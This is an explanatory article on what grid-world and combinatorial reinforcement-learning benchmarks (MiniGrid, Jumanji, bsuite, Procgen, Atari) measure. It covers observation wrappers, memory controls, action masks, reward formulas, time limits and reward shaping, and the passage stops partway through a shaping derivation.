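# What Grid-World and Combinatorial Benchmark Suites Measure in Reinforcement-Learning Agents

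## The parts of a benchmark suite

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, a second program that takes each action and returns an observation, a numerical reward, and a signal when the attempt has ended. To compare agents, researchers run them on benchmark suites, which are fixed sets of environments with a shared interface and a scoring rule. Many popular suites consist of very small artificial worlds. In a grid-world, the agent moves over a board of square tiles, one tile at a time. In a combinatorial puzzle, it builds a solution piece by piece, such as a delivery route or the moves that solve a Rubik's cube.

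### A room with a key, a door and a goal

The Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* gives the full code for a grid-world that a reader can solve on paper. The task belongs to MiniGrid, a widely used library of grid-worlds. The grid is 10 tiles by 10, with a wall around the edge. Another wall runs down column 5, counting from 0, and splits the grid into two rooms joined by a locked door in row 6. The key is in the left room, in column 3 of row 6, and the goal is the bottom right tile of the right room. The agent starts in the top left corner, facing right. Five of MiniGrid's seven actions are useful here: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up the object in front, and toggle the door in front.

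The shortest solution takes 19 actions. The agent moves forward twice, turns right, moves forward four times and picks up the key. It then moves forward, turns left, moves forward again and opens the door. Finally, it moves forward four times, turns right and moves forward twice to reach the goal.

An episode is one run of the task. In this task, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or has used 400 actions; researchers call the second case a truncation. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. A policy can be a neural network that turns each observation into probabilities over the seven actions. It can also be the list of 19 actions above, carried out in order while ignoring the observations. That is an open-loop policy, and it works every time in this room because the room is identical in every episode.

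The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. MiniGrid usually gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps used / step limit) for reaching the goal and 0 for failure, and the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page lists this formula for the official version of this task. The return is therefore 0.957 for the 19-action solution and 0.55 for a solution that takes 200 actions.

Many algorithms instead use a discounted return, which multiplies each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step before it arrives. With γ = 0.99, the same perfect episode is worth about 0.80. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the best policy depends on γ, and that researchers commonly train agents on the discounted return and then report the undiscounted one.

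### The formal model

Theorists describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), usually a tuple of the following parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the key-and-door room |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | the possible states | the agent's tile and direction, the place of the key, the condition of the door, the steps used so far |
| *A* | the actions | the seven MiniGrid actions |
| μ | the starting-state distribution | one state, the same in every episode |
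| *P* | the transition rule: the probability of each next state, given a state and an action | no chance involved; each action has one outcome |
| *R* | the reward function | 0 until the goal, then the formula above |
| γ | the discount factor | a choice of the experimenter |

The step count has to be part of the state because the reward depends on it.

Published definitions differ on whether to include μ, the initial-state distribution. *Jumanji* (Bonnet, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a suite of combinatorial puzzles, includes it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) leaves it out, which does little harm because each Atari game in the suite it discusses always started in the same state. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) also leaves it out, although its sample code puts the agent in a random place at the start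 of each episode. A reader of a MiniGrid result can therefore know the whole formal definition and still not know which starting positions or layouts the agent met.

In most grid-worlds the agent lacks the access to the state that it has in an MDP, a condition called partial observability. MiniGrid's default observation consists of a window of 7 by 7 tiles in front of the agent, the direction it faces, and a line of text that states the mission. From the starting corner, facing right, the agent can see down only to row 4, while the key and the door are both in row 6. After one turn to the right it can see the key, but the door is still one column outside the window. The formal model of partial observability is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set Ω of possible observations and a function *O* that gives the probability of each observation in each state. In an MDP the best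 policy needs only the current state, as Castro notes, but under partial observability a policy that uses only the current observation is generally not the best available, so the agent needs some memory of what it saw earlier.

### Reset and step

Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, gave the field the interface that most suites still follow or imitate. It has two main calls. *Reset* starts an episode and returns the first observation. *Step* takes an action and returns what follows from it. Gymnasium, Farama's maintained successor to Gym, keeps both calls. In its current form, one episode of the official key-and-door task looks like this:

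```python
import gymnasium, minigrid

env = gymnasium.make("MiniGrid-DoorKey-8x8-v0")   # VERSION: which code, which settings
obs, info = env.reset(seed=7)                     # RESET: which starting state or level
total, over = 0, False
while not over:
    action = policy(obs)                          # OBSERVATION: what the policy has to go on
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
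    total += reward                               # REWARD: what the score counts
    over = terminated or truncated                # END: task finished, or time ran out
```

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) maps these calls onto the MDP. Reset draws a state from μ and returns an observation of it. Step draws the next state from the transition rule and returns the reward and an observation of that state. The two end signals fit the model less neatly. *Terminated* means the agent has reached a state that ends the task, which theorists would represent as a state the agent can never leave and in which it earns no more reward. *Truncated* usually means that a time limit was reached, and the Farama Foundation's *Env* documentation places it outside the MDP. Gym originally returned a single flag, *done*, for both, and its developers split the flag in two at version 0.26.

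Each capitalised comment in the code marks a design choice that can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same. A designer can widen the 7-by-7 window, give a small reward for picking up the key, or draw a fresh layout at every reset. Designers add the suffix "-v0" so that two results under the same name refer to the same environment behaviour.

Brockman and colleagues deliberately standardised the environment and not the agent, so the interface's reset and step functions don't fix how long an agent trains or how many runs are averaged. Some suites do specify these details. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) defines an experiment as a set of environments, a fixed amount of interaction (10,000 episodes, say) and a fixed analysis that turns the agent's behaviour into a score between 0 and 1. MiniGrid supplies the environments and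 a default reward and leaves the rest to the experimenter, so two papers can both report "results on MiniGrid" but use different training lengths, numbers of runs and analyses.

### The main suites

MiniGrid began at Mila, a research institute in Montréal, as a tool for graduate students, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues put simplicity and ease of modification first. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes MiniGrid as a standard for reinforcement-learning experiments. BabyAI, which builds on MiniGrid, adds instructions in a small artificial subset of English, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) arranged BabyAI in 19 levels of rising difficulty. Each level is a distribution of missions, and each mission pairs an instruction with a starting layout.

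Jumanji is a suite of combinatorial problems. Version 1.0.0 has 22 environments: 11 routing problems, such as the travelling salesman problem; 5 packing problems, such as loading a container; and 6 logic games, including Sudoku and the Rubik's cube. Many are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. Bonnet and colleagues chose them because they resemble problems in industry.

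The *Behaviour Suite*, or bsuite, is a set of deliberately simple experiments from DeepMind, each aimed at one issue, such as memory or exploration. Its designers compare the experiments to the unit tests programmers write for single functions, and say they do not intend the suite as a leaderboard.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games. Each game has a level generator, code that builds a new layout at reset, so an agent can train on one set of levels and be tested on others. The games mainly require the agent to recognise objects on the screen and react to them.

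People tend to compare all of these suites with a larger one, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) connected an Atari 2600 emulator to a reinforcement-learning interface and reported results on 55 commercial games. The agent receives the screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions.

### Why researchers like small worlds

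Experiments in small environments run fast largely because the observations are small and the episodes are short. MiniGrid's window contains 147 numbers, compared with 33,600 pixels on an Atari screen, so a MiniGrid agent can use a much smaller network. The key-and-door room takes 19 decisions, while an episode in the first Atari experiments could run to 3,600. Frame rate explains less of the difference, since Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues reported over 3,000 frames per second for MiniGrid on a laptop in 2018, and the Atari emulator could already reach 6,000 in 2012. Later developers increased simulation speed by moving whole grid-worlds onto graphics processors, and *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) reaches millions of steps per second on a single one.

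Together, these parts determine how many experiments a research group can run. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that training one agent on one Procgen game takes about 24 GPU-hours. Training on all 16 games once therefore takes about 384 GPU-hours, not counting repeat runs to check how much of the result was due to chance. Osband and colleagues estimate that a full bsuite evaluation of one standard agent cost less than $6 at August 2019 prices.

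Designers can also set the difficulty more precisely than an Atari game allows. MiniGrid registers the key-and-door task at four sizes, from 5 by 5 to 16 by 16. The memory experiment in bsuite requires the agent to remember one bit for a set number of steps, which the experimenter raises from 1 to 100 to find where the agent starts to fail.

Another part of a suite is the means of checking an agent's answer. Ignoring the clock, the tutorial's room has fewer than 40,000 possible states, so a laptop can search them all and confirm that 19 actions is the minimum. By contrast, Bellemare and colleagues calculated that an exhaustive search one second ahead in an Atari game would take about 10⁷⁵ simulation steps. BabyAI includes a program that verifies whether the agent has carried out its instruction. For some of the Jumanji puzzles, Bonnet and colleagues could draw the best possible return as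 a line on the learning-curve plot, and an agent's distance from that line is more informative than its raw score.

The drawback of small worlds is that they leave most things out. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MiniGrid as efficient but limited in complexity, with few kinds of object and few actions.

### Three claims that a score may support

People use scores from these suites to support claims of very different strength, and the evidence for one can be worthless for another.

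A finding that algorithm A beats algorithm B applies to the exact environment, version and amount of training tested. For example, A may beat B after ten million steps but lose to it after one million. Brockman and colleagues built Gym for such comparisons. They distinguish an algorithm's final performance from its sample complexity, the amount of experience it needs to reach that performance, and warn that comparing final performance alone can turn into comparing computing budgets.

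**The agent has a particular ability, such as remembering or following instructions.** This claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In BabyAI's simplest level, GoToObj, the agent is instructed to go to an object, and the room contains only one. An agent that ignores the text can still get a perfect score, so BabyAI's designers do not include language in the competencies they list for that level. Success starts to count as evidence that the agent uses the words only when the designers add other objects to the room. The tutorial's room has a similar weakness, since the blind list of 19 actions earns the highest possible return there without any ability to find a key.

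The ALE was meant to test whether an agent is generally competent. Bellemare and colleagues called it "by definition, flawed" to judge general competence on a handful of benchmark problems with adjustable parameters, a description that fits most grid-world suites. They asked for problems that are varied, that resemble situations an agent might face in practice, and that come from an independent party, so that the experimenter's assumptions do not shape the test. Atari games meet the last condition because companies wrote them for human players. MiniGrid, bsuite and Jumanji do not, because reinforcement-learning researchers designed them for their own field.

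Papers tend to imply the claim of general competence, and few state it outright. Castro observes that when researchers compare algorithms on a standard benchmark, they suggest that the stronger one will also do better on other problems. Readers may make a similar inference about the language-model agents that now play grid games such as those of ARC-AGI-3, taking a high score as a sign of general intelligence.

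## What the agent observes and which actions it is offered

### MiniGrid's default view

MiniGrid's default observation has three parts, called *image*, *direction* and *mission*. The Farama Foundation describes the image as a compact encoding with three numbers for each cell of the window; it contains no pixels. The numbers give the kind of object in the cell, its colour and its state, in that order. Only doors use the state. According to the Farama Foundation's *Go To Object* page, 0 means open, 1 closed and 2 locked. A cell of grey wall is encoded as (2, 5, 0).

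The window turns with the agent. It covers the agent's own row and the six rows ahead, extending three cells to either side, so the agent never sees what is behind it. Where walls block the view, the cells behind them get the code for "unseen". The direction entry gives the agent's compass heading as a number from 0 to 3, and it is the only entry that relates the view to the grid's fixed axes. A typical mission is "go to the red key".

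The codes are labels, so object 4 is not twice object 2, but a neural network has to learn that. MiniGrid therefore offers a variant that replaces each triple with 20 zeros and ones, of which 11 encode the kind of object, 6 the colour and 3 the state. Both forms contain the same information, though a network may learn faster from one than from the other.

### Other views of the same grid

Researchers change the observation with wrappers, pieces of code that sit between the environment and the agent. The sizes below are for the 10-by-10 key-and-door room and follow from the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*.

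| Wrapper | What the agent receives | Numbers per step |
|---|---|---|
| none | the 7-by-7 window | 147 |
| ViewSizeWrapper, size 3 | a 3-by-3 window | 27 |
| FullyObsWrapper | the whole grid: object, colour and state of each cell | 300 |
| SymbolicObsWrapper | the whole grid: column, row and object of each cell | 300 |
| RGBImgPartialObsWrapper | a picture of the 7-by-7 window | 9,408 |
| RGBImgObsWrapper | a picture of the whole grid | 19,200 |

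A wrapper's name does not indicate everything it drops, so it is worth reading the code. FullyObsWrapper writes the agent and its direction into the agent's cell, which leaves no room for what the agent is carrying. The agent has to infer that it holds the key from the key's absence elsewhere. None of these views includes the number of steps used, although the reward depends on it. FlatObsWrapper, which the documentation suggests for code that expects a single list of numbers, returns 2,835 of them. The window takes up 147, the other 2,688 encode the mission letter by letter, and the wrapper drops the direction. ImgObsWrapper drops both the direction and the mission, so in a Go To Object room with two objects, the agent cannot know which one to go to.

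A wrapper can also add information. DirectionObsWrapper gives the agent the slope of the line from its position to the goal, which removes much of the need to search. It looks up the goal's position only at the first reset, so if the goal moves in a later episode, the slope is still calculated from the old position.

The pixel image of the window shows the same cells as the default encoding but uses 64 times as many numbers. An agent that receives it must first learn to recognise objects such as keys, so a lower score with pixels may reflect weaker perception rather than weaker planning. Researchers who test language models must similarly choose whether to present a grid as text or as an image.

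Training one algorithm on both forms of the same window would measure the difference most directly. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues ran a looser comparison between MiniGrid and its three-dimensional sibling Miniworld, where the agent sees a first-person colour image of 80 by 60 pixels. They trained an agent in MiniGrid to go to a named object, copied parts of its network into a new agent, and trained the new agent for 200,000 steps on the same task in Miniworld. They then compared the area under its reward curve with the area for an agent trained from scratch. Copying the critic, which estimates future return, raised the area by 4.0% on average. Copying the actor, which chooses actions, together with the mission encoder lowered it by 20.7%. Copying all three parts and freezing them lowered it by 31.0%. Learning to choose actions from the grid view therefore mostly hindered the agent with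 first-person images. The experiment changes the perspective and the simulator as well as the image format, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from pixels alone.

More information does not always make learning easier. MiniHack's *Observation Spaces* notes that in MiniHack, a suite of grid levels built on the game NetHack, a view cropped around the agent, 9 by 9 cells by default, can help learning. The agent cannot see the rest of the map, but similar situations look similar wherever they occur.

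### One room, three tests

The choice of wrapper hardly matters in the original key-and-door room, because an open-loop policy, which ignores observations, succeeds there. Suppose instead that the key starts each episode on a random free tile of the left room. The room has 32 tiles and the agent occupies one, which leaves 31 for the key.

With FullyObsWrapper, the agent sees the key, the door and the goal from the first step, so it only has to work out a short route from a complete map.

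With a 3-by-3 window, the agent has to search. It sees 5 of the 31 tiles from its starting corner and has seen 7 after a turn to the right, so it must explore, and it does better if it remembers where it has already looked. The default window covers 15 tiles at the start and 27 after one turn, which makes the task much less demanding. A real search with the default window requires a larger level, such as the one in the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, where the key is in a different room and the mission gives no clue to which one.

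SymbolicObsWrapper turns the room into a small memory test because it omits the state of the door, although its documentation calls the view fully observable. An agent standing in front of the door with the key gets the same observation before and after opening it, so it has to remember whether it has already opened the door. Without memory, an agent that always toggles there opens and closes the door until time runs out, and one that always moves forward is blocked by the locked door.

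However, this need for memory barely affects the score. An agent without memory can choose between toggling and moving forward with equal probability whenever it faces the door. It takes 6 actions on average to get through, compared with 2 for an agent that remembers. It still reaches the goal almost every time. With the key in its original place, the average episode grows from 19 actions to 23, and the expected return falls from 0.957 to 0.948.

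### Memory tasks that an agent can solve without memory

MiniGrid also has a task that tests memory. In the Farama Foundation's *Memory* environment, the agent starts in a small room where it sees an object. It then walks down a narrow hallway to a fork with an object at each end, and has to choose the one that matches. An agent that guesses is right half the time. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses a simplified model of the 13-by-13 version, in which a choice made without the cue has a value of exactly 1/2. A 50% success rate is therefore the baseline for judging any score, and is evidence that the agent isn't using memory.

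An agent can beat 50% with little or no memory in several ways, one of which is to look at the object again. In the smallest version, the grid is 7 cells wide, including the outer walls, and the agent can see six cells ahead, so the starting room is within range if the agent turns around at the fork. Unless a wall blocks its view, the agent needs to remember the object for only a turn or two, however long it took to walk to the fork.

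An agent without memory can also store the answer in its own position. If the hallway were two cells wide, the agent could walk in the left lane after seeing a key and in the right lane after seeing a ball. At the fork, the walls in its current view would show which lane it is in, and therefore which object to choose. This policy would always choose correctly using only the current observation. A hallway one cell wide prevents this, but a task that lets the agent pick up the first object and carry it to the fork would allow a similar policy. The level generator can also reveal the answer, for instance if the agent's starting position is correlated with the correct end.

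Even when nothing leaks, whether an agent can observe its position affects how much it has to remember. The classic task of this kind is the T-Maze of 2001, in which a cue at the start tells the agent which way to turn at the end of a corridor. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) points out that the initial cue and the current position are enough to act optimally there. A longer corridor therefore tests how long an agent can retain one fact, not how many it can hold. MiniGrid's version is slightly harder because some hallway cells look identical through the default window, so the agent cannot always tell its position from what it sees.

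Published results suggest that memory benchmarks can be solved this way, although the cause is often unclear. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) compares several memory designs, and a variant with the memory removed, on four benchmarks over 8 million training steps. As expected, the variant without memory fell short of the performance threshold on Key-to-Door and CountRecall. But it reached the threshold on MazeRunner and the T-Maze, though on the T-Maze it took longer than the agents with memory. This pattern could result from a leak, a low threshold, or a "memoryless" agent that still receives a few recent observations.

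Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that two tasks in POPGym, an earlier suite for partial observability, add random noise to simple control problems, and that agents that see only the current noisy observation already do well on them. Tao and colleagues also ran simulated walking robots with part of the state hidden, using 30 training seeds. More often than not, a recurrent network with the partial view beat a memoryless agent with the full state. The recurrent agent can't have won by recovering the hidden information, since the memoryless agent already had it. Something else about the recurrent network, or how it trained, must have helped.

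### Controls for memory

Four training runs are enough to separate most of these explanations. The letters stand for the average return of each.

| | Full view | Partial view |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory | A | B |
| Agent with memory | C | D |

Tao and colleagues start from the difference between A and B. They call an environment *memory-improvable* if agents with more state information do better than agents with less, other factors being roughly equal. If A and B are about the same, either the missing information hardly matters or something else is limiting the agents' performance, and a high D is not evidence of memory. A leak would also bring B close to A.

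Their suite, POBAX, contains only environments that pass this test. In its version of Battleship, the agent fires at a 10-by-10 grid with four hidden ships, and after each shot it observes only a hit or a miss. The floor is the score of an agent that remembers nothing beyond that latest result. For the ceiling, Tao and colleagues calculate the average score of a player who makes the best use of all previous shots. Showing the agent the ships would set the ceiling too high, since no amount of memory can reveal where they are. When the gap between floor and ceiling is too small, they sometimes widen it by hiding more from the agent. In Crafter, a survival game, they crop the inventory out of the picture, so the agent has to remember what it has collected.

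Tao and colleagues tested three memory algorithms, again with 30 seeds, and all three scored between the floor and the ceiling. This is good evidence that memory produced the gains, but only under the recommended training settings. In one MiniGrid maze with a view of only 3 by 2 cells, running 256 copies of the environment in parallel instead of 64 changed performance, even with the same total number of training steps. They left out a third maze because all three algorithms failed on it, owing to its sparse reward and difficult exploration. Such a maze may be useless for measuring memory even if solving it requires a great deal of memory.

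Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, use the other cells of the table. Their suite gives each of ten games a fully observable and a partially observable twin, with the same rules, actions and image size. They define the *observability gap* as C − D, the return an agent with memory loses when it has to infer the state. The *memory bias* is C − A, the effect of adding memory when there is nothing to remember. It follows that

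D = A + memory bias − observability gap,

so two agents can have the same score for opposite reasons. This happened with two of the seven memory models that Wang and colleagues trained, using five seeds each. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.469 and MinGRU 0.471 on the partially observable games. Gated DeltaNet's observability gap was 0.090 smaller, which suggests that it was better at reconstructing the hidden state. But its memory bias was 0.091 more negative, which cancelled the advantage. A leaderboard would show the two as equals.

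All seven models had a negative memory bias. Wang and colleagues also found that the models' estimates of future return depended on observations from early in the episode even in the fully observable games, where only the current observation matters. An agent's use of memory is therefore not evidence that the task requires it. But neither of their two measures includes B. If a game leaked its answer, an agent with memory would show a small observability gap and get undeserved credit, so a careful experimenter would also run the memoryless agent on the partially observable twin.

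### Frames in Atari games

The same problem arises in the Arcade Learning Environment, where people often treat the screen as the state. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The usual set-up deals with this in two steps. *Frame skipping* repeats each action for four frames and returns one image, which keeps the higher value of each pixel from the last two frames. *Frame stacking* gives the agent the four most recent of these images. The agent sees roughly a quarter of a second of play, with half of the frames missing, and nothing earlier.

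Castro concludes that each frame is an observation and that the ALE is a POMDP, with frame stacking as a partial remedy. If one frame were the full state, extra frames would add no information. Castro varied both settings for DQN, the deep-learning algorithm that made Atari a popular benchmark in 2015. The test ran five seeds per setting on Atari-5, a set of five games that other researchers selected because results on them predict results on the full suite. The learning curves differed greatly, though Castro gives no single figure for the size of the effect.

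A change in performance is better evidence of hidden state when it comes from frame stacking than from frame skipping. Stacking more frames mainly gives the agent more information, although it also enlarges the network's input. Frame skipping also changes the control problem, because with a skip of four the agent decides 15 times a second and each action lasts longer. Performance could therefore change with the skip even if every frame revealed the full state. If two DQN results on Atari differ in either setting, they come from different tasks.

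### Which actions the agent can choose

Designers also decide how many useless actions the agent has to learn to avoid. MiniGrid offers the same seven actions in every task, even if some have no use there. In Go To Object, picking up, dropping and toggling are unused, so an agent that acts at random wastes three sevenths of its actions.

The ALE, by contrast, usually offers the agent a reduced set of actions. In some Atari games several joystick positions have the same effect. In Phoenix, for example, pushing the stick left, up-left or down-left moves the player left. Most software libraries therefore use a *minimal action set* by default, which cuts the 18 actions to 8 in Phoenix. Castro compared DQN with and without the reduction, again with five seeds, and found that the choice can have a large impact on reported performance. The reduction also makes the number of actions vary between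 games, and it uses human knowledge of each game to spare the agent a little exploration.

An action mask lists the actions that are legal in the current state and is updated at every step. Bonnet and colleagues report a mask as part of the observation in 14 of Jumanji's 22 environments. The Rubik's Cube environment has none because every turn is always legal.

How much of a problem a mask removes depends on the rules. In the travelling salesman problem, the agent picks cities one at a time and must visit each exactly once. With 20 cities, an agent that picks at random from all 20 at each step produces a valid tour about once in 43 million attempts. If a mask excludes the cities already visited, every tour is valid. The agent no longer has to learn what a valid tour is, and the score measures only how short its tours are. In graph colouring, a mask that excludes the neighbours' colours guarantees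 a valid colouring, so the agent only has to reduce the number of colours. A Minesweeper mask can exclude squares that are already open, but it cannot exclude the mines without revealing where they are, so nearly all of the difficulty remains.

Bonnet and colleagues also apply the mask to their random baseline, which picks uniformly from the valid actions and is therefore much harder to beat. An unmasked random agent would almost never complete a tour, so a trained agent could look impressive next to it merely by obeying the rules. A masked random agent completes every tour, with an average length of about 10.4 for 20 cities scattered uniformly over a unit square. Any improvement on 10.4 has to come from choosing better among legal moves. Similarly, when a masked agent is compared with an unmasked one, a difference in their scores could come from better choices among legal moves or from the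 mask ruling out illegal ones.

A mask can also reveal part of the state. In the key-and-door room with SymbolicObsWrapper, the agent could not see whether the door was open. If MiniGrid supplied a mask, it would rule out moving forward in front of a closed door but not an open one, so the agent could solve the room in 19 actions without memory.

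## Rewards, shaping and the end of an episode

### Two different agents with a return of 0.65

The simplest task in MiniGrid is an empty room. In the 8-by-8 version, the agent starts in the top left corner, facing right, and the goal is in the bottom right corner. As in the key-and-door room, success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps used / step limit), according to the Farama Foundation's *Empty* page. The limit is 256 steps, four times the square of the grid's width. rlevo, a Rust library that copies MiniGrid's rooms, uses the same limit and layout. The shortest solution takes 11 actions (five steps forward, a right turn and five more steps forward), for a return of 0.961.

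Suppose a paper reports a mean return of 0.65 in this room. The agent may be slow but reliable, reaching the goal in every episode after 100 steps, for a return of 0.648. Or it may be fast but erratic, taking the perfect route in 67.5% of episodes and running out of time in the rest, for a mean of 0.649. Both results follow from one formula:

mean return = *p* × (1 − 0.9 × *L* / *T*)

Here *p* is the success rate, *L* is the average number of steps in successful episodes, and *T* is the step limit. The mean return alone can't determine both *p* and *L*, so a paper should report *p*, *L* and *T* separately. The average length of all episodes is a poor substitute for *L* because each failure counts as 256 steps. By that measure, the slow agent averages 100 steps and the erratic one 91, so they again look similar.

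The ambiguity is worse at low scores. A mean return of 0.1 could come from an agent that earns the full reward in a tenth of episodes and fails in the rest, or from one that always reaches the goal on the last permitted step.

A generous step limit also means that speed barely affects the score. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) works through an 8-by-8 key-and-door room with a limit of 640 steps, where an 18-step solution scores 0.9747 and a 28-step solution 0.9606. Taking ten extra steps in every episode would therefore lower the average score about as much as failing 1.5% of episodes. The 28-step solution also scores about the same as a perfect run in the empty room, so returns from rooms with different limits aren't comparable.

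A return of 0 can also have different causes. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues, 2019) studies how agents learn to avoid danger in MiniGrid rooms with lava. Agents earned 0 whether they fell into the lava or ran out of time, so the return alone doesn't show which happened.

Other suites have similar problems. According to MiniHack's *Reward Function* page, the default reward is +1 for reaching the staircase and −0.01 for each action that doesn't advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall. An agent that always finds the stairs but bumps into walls 30 times per episode averages 0.70, the same as an agent that finds them in 70% of episodes and never hits a wall.

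### A reward that depends on the clock

Pignatelli, Lange and colleagues (2024) object to the reward formula on other grounds in *NAVIX*, a fast reimplementation of MiniGrid. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, but MiniGrid's reward also depends on the number of steps used. Pignatelli and colleagues write that this might call past MiniGrid results into question, and NAVIX gives a flat reward of 1 for success.

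Other researchers have changed the reward too. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) replaces it with −1 for each step and, at the goal, a bonus equal to the step limit. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.minigrid_env* overwrites every positive MiniGrid reward with 1.

The reward is Markov if the state includes the step count, but MiniGrid's observations don't include it. In the empty room this hardly affects the best policy, since the shortest route is best at any step count. It can still slow learning, because the same final step may earn 0.96 or 0.10 depending on how many steps came before, which the agent can't see.

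The number of steps already taken does affect the best policy when the agent can trade safety for speed. Suppose a safe route takes 25 steps, and a shortcut past some lava takes 11. At the start of an episode, the shortcut has the higher expected return if the chance of falling in is below 5%. After 200 of the 256 steps, falling in forfeits less reward, so the threshold rises to 19%. An agent that can't tell how many steps have passed can't follow this policy. Pignatelli and colleagues' objection is therefore stronger for rooms with such risks than for plain navigation.

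The choice of reward can also change which agent scores higher. The table shows the mean return of the slow agent and the erratic agent in the empty room.

| Reward | Slow agent: always succeeds, 100 steps | Erratic agent: succeeds in 67.5% of episodes, 11 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid's formula | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Flat 1 at the goal | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| −1 per step, +256 at the goal | 157 | 83 |
| Flat 1 at the goal, discounted with γ = 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

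With a flat reward and no discount, the mean return is simply the success rate. It's easy to interpret, but contains nothing about speed.

### Training on one reward and reporting another

Researchers often train on the discounted return but report the undiscounted one, and the last row of the table shows why this matters. With a flat reward, γ = 0.99 favours the erratic agent during training, although the slow agent has the better success rate. The preference switches at about γ = 0.9956, so γ = 0.999 would favour the slow agent. An algorithm that scores better with a higher γ may just be training on something closer to the reported score.

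MiniGrid's reward formula already penalises time, so a discount penalises it again. At γ = 0.99, the slow agent's return falls from 0.65 to 0.24, while the erratic agent's falls only to 0.59.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained their agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 to stop the value estimates from diverging, but scored them without a discount. Their environments usually give −1 per step for up to 100 steps. An agent that wanders until time runs out therefore scores −100, but the discounted return it trains on is about −63.

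Reward clipping creates another mismatch. DQN, the Atari algorithm described earlier, trained on rewards that counted every gain in points as +1 and every loss as −1. This let its developers use the same learning settings in games whose scores differ by orders of magnitude, but the agent received the same reward for a large gain as for a small one.

For Jumanji's PacMan, Bonnet and colleagues list rewards of 10 for a pellet, 20 for a power pellet and 200 for a ghost. Reward clipping reduces each of these to 1, so an agent choosing between two pellets and one ghost would take the pellets and score 20 points instead of 200.

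Leike and colleagues avoided this problem for A2C, one of their two algorithms, by dividing every reward by the largest one the environment can give in a single step. In PacMan, assuming the agent catches one ghost at a time, the three rewards would become 0.05, 0.1 and 1, which preserves their proportions. However, this scaling can make small rewards hard to learn from.

### Running out of time

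Many algorithms learn by estimating the value of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards a target:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

When the task has really ended, there is no future reward, so the algorithm sets the next state's value to zero. A time limit complicates this, because it can stop the episode before the task has ended. Suppose time runs out when the agent is one step from the goal in the flat-reward version of the empty room. The target is 0 if the algorithm treats this as a true ending, but about 0.99 if it bootstraps, meaning that it uses the next state's estimated value instead. Without a clock, the agent can't distinguish this situation from episodes where it reaches the same tile with plenty of time left.

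In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue that the right way to handle a time limit depends on its purpose. If the task is to do as well as possible within a fixed time, the agent should observe how much time remains. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience in training, the algorithm should bootstrap when the episode is cut off. They found that these changes improved performance and stability on several control tasks.

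MiniGrid falls between the two cases. Its time limit is part of the task, since it appears in the reward formula and an agent that reaches it scores 0, but the agent can't observe how much time has passed. MiniGrid signals truncation separately from termination, so a programmer can choose to bootstrap when time runs out. In rlevo's copy of the empty room, a timeout is marked as a termination. The same algorithm could therefore learn from different targets in the two programs, even with the same room, reward and limit. A similar question arises when Atari libraries end a training episode at the loss of a life.

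A paper should therefore report the time limit, whether the algorithm bootstraps when an episode reaches it, and whether the agent can observe the current time step.

### Shaping rewards

A reward given only at the goal is hard to learn from, because an agent acting at random may never reach it. Designers often add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. In the 10-by-10 key-and-door room, an obvious choice is a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key.

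Rewarding every key pickup would ruin the task, because the best policy would be to stay in the first room. The agent can pick up the key on its eighth action, then drop it and pick it up again until the 400 steps run out. That earns 19.7, compared with about 1.06 for picking up the key once and solving the room.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this problem. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sets out their result and adds a condition for tasks that end. The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is then

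*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

In the key-and-door room, Φ could be 0.1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, picking up the key adds 0.1 to the agent's reward and dropping it subtracts 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it.

The general argument comes from adding up the extra rewards over an episode of *N* steps:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(*s*ɴ) − Φ(*s*ɴ₋₁)]

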